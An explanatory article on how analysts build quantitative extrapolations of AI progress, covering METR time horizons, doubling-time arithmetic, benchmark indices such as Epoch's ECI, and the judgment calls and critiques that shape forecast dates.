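# Where analyst judgment enters quantitative extrapolations of AI trends

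## How an AI trend extrapolation is built, and where choices arise

Trend extrapolation is a forecasting method in which an analyst fits a curve to past measurements and reads future values or dates from it. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often use it because several measures of that progress have risen at a fairly steady rate for years. The public usually sees a headline figure, a single number or date such as "doubling every seven months" or "2030". To produce that figure, an analyst makes several judgment calls, which are choices that the data do not settle and that a competent analyst could have made differently. A complete set of these choices is called a specification. Two analysts who start from the same raw results but use different specifications can produce forecasts that are years apart.

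The simplest quantity to extrapolate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Training compute for frontier models (the most advanced of their day) has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted this RAND review, and human researchers checked it.

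Benchmark scores come closer to what most people want to know. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. This brought the test close to saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models.

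METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, rates each model by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time (or 80% of the time, in a stricter version). A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes. When a model succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than a person, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

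Timelines models forecast a larger event, such as the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work, and combine measured trends with assumptions about things nobody has measured. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, for instance, compared projected computing power with estimates of the computation in a human brain and put the median date around 2050.

### From raw results to a date

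An extrapolation usually has six steps. The analyst chooses a measure, scores the models on it, decides which models and dates to include, fits a curve, defines the event of interest and reads off the date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, includes all six steps, starting with timing people on computer tasks and ending with a date around 2030.

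Kwa and colleagues chose their measure because they wanted one scale for models from 2019 and models from 2025. Ordinary benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, as the METR researcher David Rein explained in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do badly at first, then saturate the test within a few years, so anyone who wants a longer view has to compare different benchmarks by eye. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take humans between one second and about 30 hours.

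Next, the team collected more than 800 human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task with usable baselines, they took the geometric mean of the successful times and excluded the failures. Rein told AXRP that counting failures would also be reasonable, since a qualified person's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but that using this evidence well would take more participants. The team then fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to task length, and read the 50% horizon from the curve.

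The paper's chart plots 13 models by release date, and someone also had to choose which models to include. METR warns on its page that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, because the organisation has limited capacity and skips some releases. The team drew an exponential curve through the points, with a doubling time of about seven months. They defined the event as a horizon of one month, counted as 167 working hours, and the extrapolated trend reached it between late 2028 and early 2031.

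### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Charts of this kind almost always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on such an axis, and the steepness of the line gives the doubling time.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. A doubling time of seven months means about 3.3-fold annual growth, and three and a half months means almost elevenfold, because halving the doubling time squares the annual factor. The fourfold to sixfold annual growth in training compute corresponds to a doubling time of between 4.6 and 6 months.

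A logarithmic axis also carries the easily missed assumption that equal ratios are equally large steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. Tasks hardly became harder for the models as the time humans needed rose from about two minutes to 30. A jump in horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on the chart.

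### The arrival date

Suppose a quantity stands at level L₀ on date t₀ and doubles every *d* months. By date *t* it has gone through (t − t₀)/d doublings, so its level is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

To find when it reaches a target T, set L(t) equal to T, divide by L₀ and take logarithms to base 2. That leaves (t − t₀)/d = log₂(T/L₀), or in words:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target / current level)

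The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 160-hour horizon takes log₂(10) = 3.32 doublings, since three doublings reach 128 hours and about a third of another covers the rest. If the doubling time is seven months, this takes 23 months, so a forecaster who starts from January 2027 gets December 2028. If the doubling time is three and a half months, the forecast is December 2027.

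The same formula roughly reproduces METR's date. In March 2025 the best model in the paper had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and 167 hours is 200 times that, or 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon reaches 167 hours in the late summer of 2029. The date also depends on how the analyst defines the event. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons and grew at a similar pace, so requiring 80% reliability adds another 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months.

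Errors in the two main inputs behave very differently, as some worked waiting times show.

| Current level | Doubling time | Wait for 160 hours | Wait for 1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 7 months | 23.3 months | 46.5 months |
| 8 hours | 7 months | 30.3 months | 53.5 months |
| 16 hours | 3.5 months | 11.6 months | 23.3 months |
| 8 hours | 3.5 months | 15.1 months | 26.8 months |

If the true level is eight hours and not 16, the forecast date moves back by one doubling time, however distant the target. Kwa and colleagues could therefore write that their broad conclusion, that agents will do days or weeks of software work in under a decade, would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. Such an error amounts to 3.32 doublings, or just under two years at their pace. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, so it shifts the date by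 more months the further out the target is. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on Substack, concludes that policymakers should watch the slope and not worry whether the best model stands at 12 hours or 16. The arithmetic supports this, since the gap between 12 and 16 hours shifts the forecast by about three months at the slower pace and six weeks at the faster one.

An error in measured time horizons leaves the slope of the trend unchanged only if it is about the same factor for every model. An error that grows with task length changes the slope. Suppose measured horizons doubled eight times in 56 months, but the latest were twice their true length while the earliest were correct. Then the true horizons doubled only seven times, and the doubling time is eight months instead of seven. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied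 the treatment of the human completion times in METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is good evidence for the slope, but METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

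A forecast that Cotra made in January 2026 combined the formula with judgment. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. Doubling slightly less than twice a year implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the recent pace looked as if it might be faster, so Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours. Soon afterwards METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that this model came out only two and a half months after the five-hour one. At a seven-month doubling time, the increase from five hours to 12 should have taken almost nine months. Either the pace had quickened or the measurement was too high, and METR's 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was wide enough to be consistent with both explanations.

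### What a confidence interval covers

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, provided the model behind it is right. METR builds its intervals by resampling. A computer randomly draws task families from the suite, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. It re-estimates the horizon from that sample and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows the sampling error, which is how much the estimate depends on which tasks and attempts happened to be included. This error was very large for Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than two years of forecast at the seven-month pace. Understanding AI quoted Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

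Specification uncertainty is the spread in results that comes from the analyst's choices. An interval usually leaves it out, because every resampled estimate uses the same specification. METR (2026) examined what its own intervals omit, chiefly the shape of the success curve and the noise in human task times. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which delays an arrival date by about 0.6 of a doubling time. Most alternatives stayed inside the published intervals, and METR concluded that task selection, which the intervals do cover, mattered more than any modelling choice.

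The omitted uncertainty need not be the larger part, but it behaves differently from sampling error. More tasks and more attempts reduce sampling error but don't correct a poorly chosen curve. Most of the alternatives METR tried also shortened the 50% horizons, and a bias shared across models doesn't average out as random noise does. An analyst can bring some of the omitted uncertainty into the intervals. When ErnestScribbler let the human completion times vary along with everything else, the horizon intervals widened by 14%. For choices that resampling can't cover, an analyst has to rerun the forecast under other specifications. The most thorough version, a multiverse analysis, runs every reasonable specification.

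### The garden of forking paths

Analysts make many of these choices after they have seen the data. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how this can produce misleading results even when everyone is honest. It contrasts this problem with "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think it is far more common for a researcher to run a single sensible test without noticing that they made a choice, even though they would have run a different, equally sensible test had the data come out differently.

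Gelman and Loken's clearest example is a pair of psychology papers, published in the same journal in the same year, about women's behaviour at peak fertility. One team defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. The other used days 7 to 14, compared them with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Both teams had defensible rules, and both found a statistically significant effect. Gelman and Loken object that the published significance levels don't account for the analyses each team would have run if its data had been different, though they don't accuse either team of cheating.

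Suppose a new AI model falls far above the fitted trend line. The analyst might keep it in the fit, exclude it as a noisy measurement, or decide that a new, faster trend began a year or two earlier. There are good arguments for each option, but the question would not have come up if the model had fallen on the line. The data therefore influence the forecast both through the fit and through the choice of what to fit, and the usual uncertainty interval accounts only for the fit.

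It is less clear how far the argument applies to AI trends. Gelman and Loken wrote about significance tests in small, noisy studies, and they say that having multiple analysis paths would not be a major problem where effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. The growth in time horizons since 2019, from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of many hours, is a large effect, and it is hard to imagine a reasonable specification in which it disappears. The claim that growth sped up in 2024 is more vulnerable to this problem because it rests on a shorter stretch of data and on comparisons between a few models.

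For experiments, Gelman and Loken point to preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. This is hard to apply to AI trends because the results for past models are public. Anyone fitting a curve has probably already seen them, so fresh data can come only from models that haven't been tested yet. Cotra's forecast was recorded before such data arrived, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours, and by early March Cotra was already calling it much too conservative.

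## Choosing the benchmark, task suite or index

Cotra forecast METR's time horizon on software tasks. A forecaster who followed computer use or self-driving instead would have started from a different level and seen a different pace. Later steps can't undo this choice, because coding results can't be used to estimate how quickly models are learning to drive, however the curve is fitted.

### One measure, nine benchmarks

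METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics contests, science questions, programming, computer use through a screen or browser, video understanding and Tesla's self-driving software.

Most of these benchmarks lacked the data METR needed. The success curve behind a time horizon has two parameters, the horizon itself and a slope, β, which measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR could estimate both from results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard ones. For many benchmarks, the only public figure was each model's overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. METR therefore set β to 0.6, roughly the average on its own software tasks, and found the horizon at which the predicted overall score matched the actual one.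 A β of 0.6 means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

An error in the borrowed slope, β, matters little for scores near the middle of the scale but a lot for scores near the top, where the newest models usually are. If every task on a benchmark takes people 30 minutes, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of 30 minutes, whatever β is. On the same benchmark, a model that scores 80% would have a horizon of about two and a half hours if β is 0.6, but only 67 minutes if β is 1.2, and more than 12 hours if β is 0.3. METR found this problem with LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems whose true β is well above 0.6. The shortcut made progress there look faster than the more detailed data did. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the original estimates.

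In early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in mathematics, science questions and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on METR's software suite doubled about every four months, near the middle of that range. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software, which METR estimated with a different method, doubled only about every 20 months.

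Models passed those levels long ago, but the spread still matters. A domain that starts 50 times lower and grows at the same pace is 5.6 doublings behind, which is just under two years at four months per doubling. Slower growth can cause a much longer delay. A tenfold increase takes ten months at the three-month doubling time METR found for one mathematics contest, but five and a half years at Tesla's doubling time.

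METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This is encouraging for anyone extrapolating a time horizon, but it applies only to domains where the measure works. METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half the models, because task length is then a poor guide to difficulty. Video understanding was left out for this reason. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, which would have given it a nearly meaningless "horizon" of over 1,000 minutes. Such cases may be common. Fithian cites later work in which human completion time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

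The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured skills at which AI is improving quickly. METR points out that people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. It also notes that the nine benchmarks barely cover the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### How an index combines benchmarks

An analyst who doesn't want a forecast to depend on one domain can merge many benchmarks into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. It adapts item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

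score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how sharply scores rise as models pass that point.

Results from models tested on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common difficulty scale. If two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 73% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one, the curve puts its capability one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and two units below the second's. The benchmarks are therefore three units apart. If a newer model is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 50%, it must be two units more capable than the older model.

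Ho and colleagues estimate all these quantities at once from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fit the curve only to the existing scores, add a mild penalty that discourages extreme estimates, and drop any model tested on three benchmarks or fewer. Changing this cutoff made little difference. The gaps are more of a problem for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those are.

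The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or units. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on that scale, while the public ECI uses a different one with scores above 100. The choice of anchor can't change which model is ahead or how one slope compares with another, but it can cause errors when people compare two indices. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic anchored it to the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high on Epoch's scale.

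The choice of benchmarks has more influence on the result. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An index with more coding would therefore move Anthropic's models up. Each benchmark enters the index as one average score, so if a publisher split a benchmark into two similar halves, its weight would roughly double without any new questions.

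Two indices can seem to disagree even when the mix of benchmarks behind them is the same. Todd noticed that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, seemed to be on trend on Epoch's index but looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's, and guessed that Anthropic's version contained more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. A reader then pointed out that the score on Epoch's scale was only a conversion of Anthropic's own numbers. Both readings therefore came from the same test results, but one chart compared Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models and the other with models from every developer, which could explain the difference.

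### Are the steps on the scale equal?

A capability score ranks models, but it is much less certain that it measures the distances between them, which claims about acceleration depend on. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.95. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a METR finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if a unit near the top of the scale is as large as a unit further down.

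One objection is that nobody has shown that equal differences on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. If a scale is only ordinal, meaning that it gives only the order, then any transformation that preserves the order is equally valid. Suppose three models released a year apart score 1, 2 and 3. Progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, so progress appears to accelerate, while taking their square roots makes it appear to slow down. Time horizons have the same problem. Measured in hours, the step from a five-hour horizon to a 12-hour one is larger than all the progress before it. Measured in doublings, it is only about one and a quarter of many.

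In the ECI, the assumed S-curve determines how much each gain in a benchmark score counts. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%. The method applies the same shape of curve to every benchmark, and a different shape would give different distances. The mix of benchmarks also changed in 2024, when many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the time developers began to release models trained to reason at length. If the new tests suited the new models, the index could speed up without any change in the underlying pace of progress. METR's suite also switches from one kind of task to another, from single actions that take seconds to longer projects, so the 2024 speed-ups in the two measures may not be independent evidence. WeirdML, a single machine-learning benchmark, shows no such speed-up.

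The best reply is that the scale agrees with quantities that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues estimated capability without using release dates, training compute or human task times, yet the scores rise roughly linearly with time and with the logarithm of training compute. A straight line fitted between the scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizon also explains 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). In Fithian's check on METR's data, ability scores that don't assume a linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time were, after rescaling, almost identical to METR's published log horizons. Anyone who proposes a nonlinear transformation of the index therefore has to explain why several other measures would need the same transformation.

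This reply is convincing for the long, fairly straight trend but much less so for a change in slope. Any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly, and an R² of 0.85 could easily occur even if one of them changed slope. Fithian's scores also rely on the same S-curve as METR's. The slope ratio of 1.95 therefore describes the ECI, and it remains unclear whether capability itself sped up by that much.

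Comparing how long different developers take to get from one score to another partly avoids the problem of depending on the benchmark's scale. If one developer's models took eight months and a rival's took four to cover the same range, stretching the scale wouldn't change those times. But the frontier passes each level only once, so this comparison can't show whether the frontier itself has accelerated.

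### Which tasks happen to be in the suite

Even an analyst who has settled on METR's time horizon must decide which tasks to count. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, even by accident. METR re-estimated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop is about three quarters of a doubling, which shifts a forecast by about five months if horizons double every seven months.

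Nearly all of the drop, which was almost five hours, came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6, and on another it rose from 25% to 100%. METR doubts that the model cheated, because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks, and the model is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. There is a real argument for keeping these tasks, since they seem to reflect a real skill, but there is also one for dropping them, and METR calls the private-only version a reasonable approach.

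According to METR, the mix of tasks at each length is the largest source of uncertainty in its results. The suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. There are few tasks at any given length, and they vary in subject and in how "messy" they are. A model's horizon can therefore depend on, for example, whether the ten-hour tasks are mostly cybersecurity puzzles or mostly machine-learning experiments. METR estimates that the effect is often a factor of two in either direction, which moves a forecast earlier or later by one doubling time.

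Adding tasks makes the estimates more precise. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which considerably narrowed the intervals for recent models. When METR re-estimated older models' horizons on the new suite, the estimates changed mainly because of the new tasks and random noise.

However, adding more tasks of the same kind can't fix a bias in the kind of task. METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling its existing tasks, so they can't show how results would differ on kinds of work the suite leaves out. *How to game the METR plot* criticises the earlier suite for this bias. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that decided the newest models' horizons, so one or two extra successes raised a horizon noticeably. Most of those 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks,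 which developers already train for. The post argues that a chart built on the skills developers are working on hardest will probably not generalise to other skills, though it does not accuse developers of targeting METR's chart.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Nearly all these measures rely mainly on tasks that a computer can mark. A program scores each of METR's 228 tasks, and the mathematics and coding benchmarks in the ECI have answers that are easy to verify. Automatic marking makes a benchmark cheap and objective. It also makes the skill easier to train, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best when a computer can check each attempt. Benchmark scores may therefore rise faster than usefulness at work that is hard to check. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models did much worse on less structured tasks.

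This effect has been hard to detect in METR's suite. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had written that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's longer tasks on various properties, then compared the grades with how difficult the tasks were for models. The analysis left the post's author more inclined to think that simple, measurable properties of tasks don't describe the agents' strengths well. However, the suite is a poor place to look for the effect because a program scores every task, so the truly uncheckable ones are missing.

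METR has begun to use much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on both in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Exponential growth continued in coding.

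These results show a gap in current performance, but they don't yet give a forecaster a trend, because a test on which every model scores zero shows no change over time. Models would score zero whether they were one release or many years away from a useful design. Tests like these also need expert judges, which makes them slow to repeat for every new model. In its September review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a task in open-ended research and a benchmark of conceptual reasoning, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

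Company data suggest a wide gap between benchmark results and everyday use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. That is a little over five doublings, or almost two years if horizons double every four months. The exact multiples deserve some caution, since one side is converted from an index and the other comes from the companies' own records. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. This matters more for extrapolation, because a widening gap means that the benchmark gives the wrong doubling time for real work.

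### One benchmark, several side by side, or an index

A single benchmark makes sense when it comes close to measuring what is being forecast. METR's suite is a natural choice for forecasting when agents will complete day-long software tasks. Its unit is easy to understand, and a reader who doubts the result can ask what the tasks were. Using one benchmark to represent AI progress in general is much riskier. Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's time horizons from individual benchmarks and got a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 with enough data, well below the 0.85 for their combined score. SWE-bench Verified, which also tests coding, did worse than guessing the average horizon.

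Reporting several benchmarks separately shows where they disagree. An average over METR's nine would have hidden the difference between mathematics and driving, the study's most useful finding for a forecaster. Separate reporting suits questions about automating a whole job or a whole economy, because METR expects the date of full automation to depend on the last skills that AI masters. However, it gives no single date, and an author with many charts can put the most striking one first.

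An index is the best choice for a long history. Benchmarks saturate within a few years, but an index can carry on from one to the next, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 appear on one scale even when few tests can separate both from their rivals. A lucky result on any one test also affects an index less. However, its unit has no everyday meaning, and its weights depend on which benchmarks people happened to build. An analyst can partly check the effect of that dependence by leaving out the mathematics benchmarks, then the coding ones, and seeing whether the slope stays about the same. This is quick to do because Ho and colleagues have published their code and a fit takes a few seconds.

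## Turning task results into a single score

After choosing its tasks, METR has to reduce thousands of passes and failures to one time horizon per model. It estimates how long each task takes a person and chooses a type of curve to relate a model's success to that length. Other reasonable choices would barely change the long-run doubling time but could halve or double a recent model's horizon.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

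METR runs each model on each task several times, about eight in the original study and six more recently. It converts partial scores into a pass or a fail, and it has to choose the pass mark. For most of the longer tasks, METR uses the target score it gave its human participants. For RE-Bench, whose tasks all count as eight hours long, it uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

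METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the ECI uses. The revised version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

p(t) = σ(β × (log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β is the slope of the curve and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t = h. A computer searches for the values of *h* and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable.

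Some tasks are near copies, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR groups them into about 80 families and reduces the weight of the large ones. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task. METR fits each model separately and does not use release dates until it draws the trend.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of METR's data follow this pattern. If a model's attempts at a task were independent, they would all have the same result for about 60% of model-task pairs, according to Fithian and Drew Nguyen, but the actual share is 83%. Running a model more often on the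 same tasks therefore adds little information.

### The 80% horizon

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate *p*:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in the first bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours. If β is 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or two hours. If β is 2, success falls more steeply around eight hours, the exponent is 1/2, and the 80% horizon is four hours. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have 80% horizons that differ by a factor of eight.

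These slopes assume natural logarithms. The slope of 0.6 that METR borrowed for its comparison of nine benchmarks was measured per doubling of task length, so it corresponds to 0.87 here. At that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is the usual gap in METR's original data. Claude Opus 4.6 has a much flatter curve, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability therefore has to wait another 3.4 doublings, which takes almost two years at seven months per doubling, compared with 16 months for a fivefold gap.

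Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at both thresholds, 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. However, the 80% figure is not a separate measurement, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and, as METR explains in a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, these can't fit the top and bottom of the curve independently. A model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve.

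Many uses of AI would need much higher reliability than 80%, but METR can't measure horizons at those levels with this suite. The same note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

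### Whose working time?

METR hires people to attempt the tasks, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. These people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they lack the background knowledge that an experienced employee brings to a task. Someone who maintains software, for example, remembers its earlier bugs and knows where to look for a new one. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

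Few choices in the method matter as much as whose working times are used to measure task length. On a small sample of real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will match experienced staff should therefore divide the starting horizon by five to 18. This makes the forecast date later by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 29 months if the horizon doubles every seven months.

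METR averages people's completion times for a task using the geometric mean. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic scale and limits the influence of one very slow person. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would increase its task lengths by about 25%.

METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks in its current suite, by Fithian's count, and relies on an expert's estimate instead. These tasks are concentrated among the ones that matter most for new models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. In March 2026, METR checked expert estimates using tasks that also had a measured time. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Measured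 times were not much better, with 80% of individual attempts within a factor of three.

### Failed attempts

METR discards failed attempts, which removes almost half the data on the longer tasks, where only 286 of the 558 attempts in the original study succeeded. METR defends this by arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The alternative is survival analysis, a method from medical statistics used when researchers stop observing before the event occurs. An unsuccessful five-hour attempt would then count as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, and measured task lengths would rise.

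ErnestScribbler estimated in November 2026 that counting failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time hardly changes, so at seven months per doubling, the higher horizons bring a forecast forward by two and a half to four months.

A more radical proposal is to estimate a success curve for people as well as for models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task at which it is still more reliable than METR's human participants. On this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But the definition relies on METR's human success rates, which METR gives little weight because it thinks the participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so the comparison with people may be less fair than it seems.

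The result also depends far too heavily on those success rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The measure's proponent warned readers not to take that number literally in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. Assuming that well-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks reduces the model's horizon to 35.9 minutes. The horizon is where the human and AI curves cross, and when the curves are almost parallel, a small shift in either can move that point a long way.

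### Witkin's critique

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's data on how long tasks take people is too poor to support meaningful conclusions. Each longer task has about three successful attempts, many by the same people, and METR recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most participants could earn more by working slowly. METR's own review of 50 recordings also suggests that the times may be too long. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

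METR did not comment for Witkin's article, but its January note discusses many of the same points. METR accepts that top engineers would be faster than its participants and that other conventions could change the horizons by more than 25%. It says consistency mattered most because the study's main purpose was to estimate the slope of the trend rather than the horizon of any one model.

Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be consistent across task lengths. Very short tasks take about the same time whoever does them, while specialists might finish long ones much faster than METR's participants did. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and the true doubling time would be longer. This is a good objection because an error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend.

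Overestimating long tasks relative to short ones changes the slope less when the trend covers more doublings. According to METR's note, the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks fourfold relative to the shortest, two of those doublings would disappear, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to just over eight. For it to rise to 14 months, METR would need to have overestimated the longest tasks a hundredfold. Witkin's claim that the graph shows almost nothing is therefore hard to accept for the growth since 2019.

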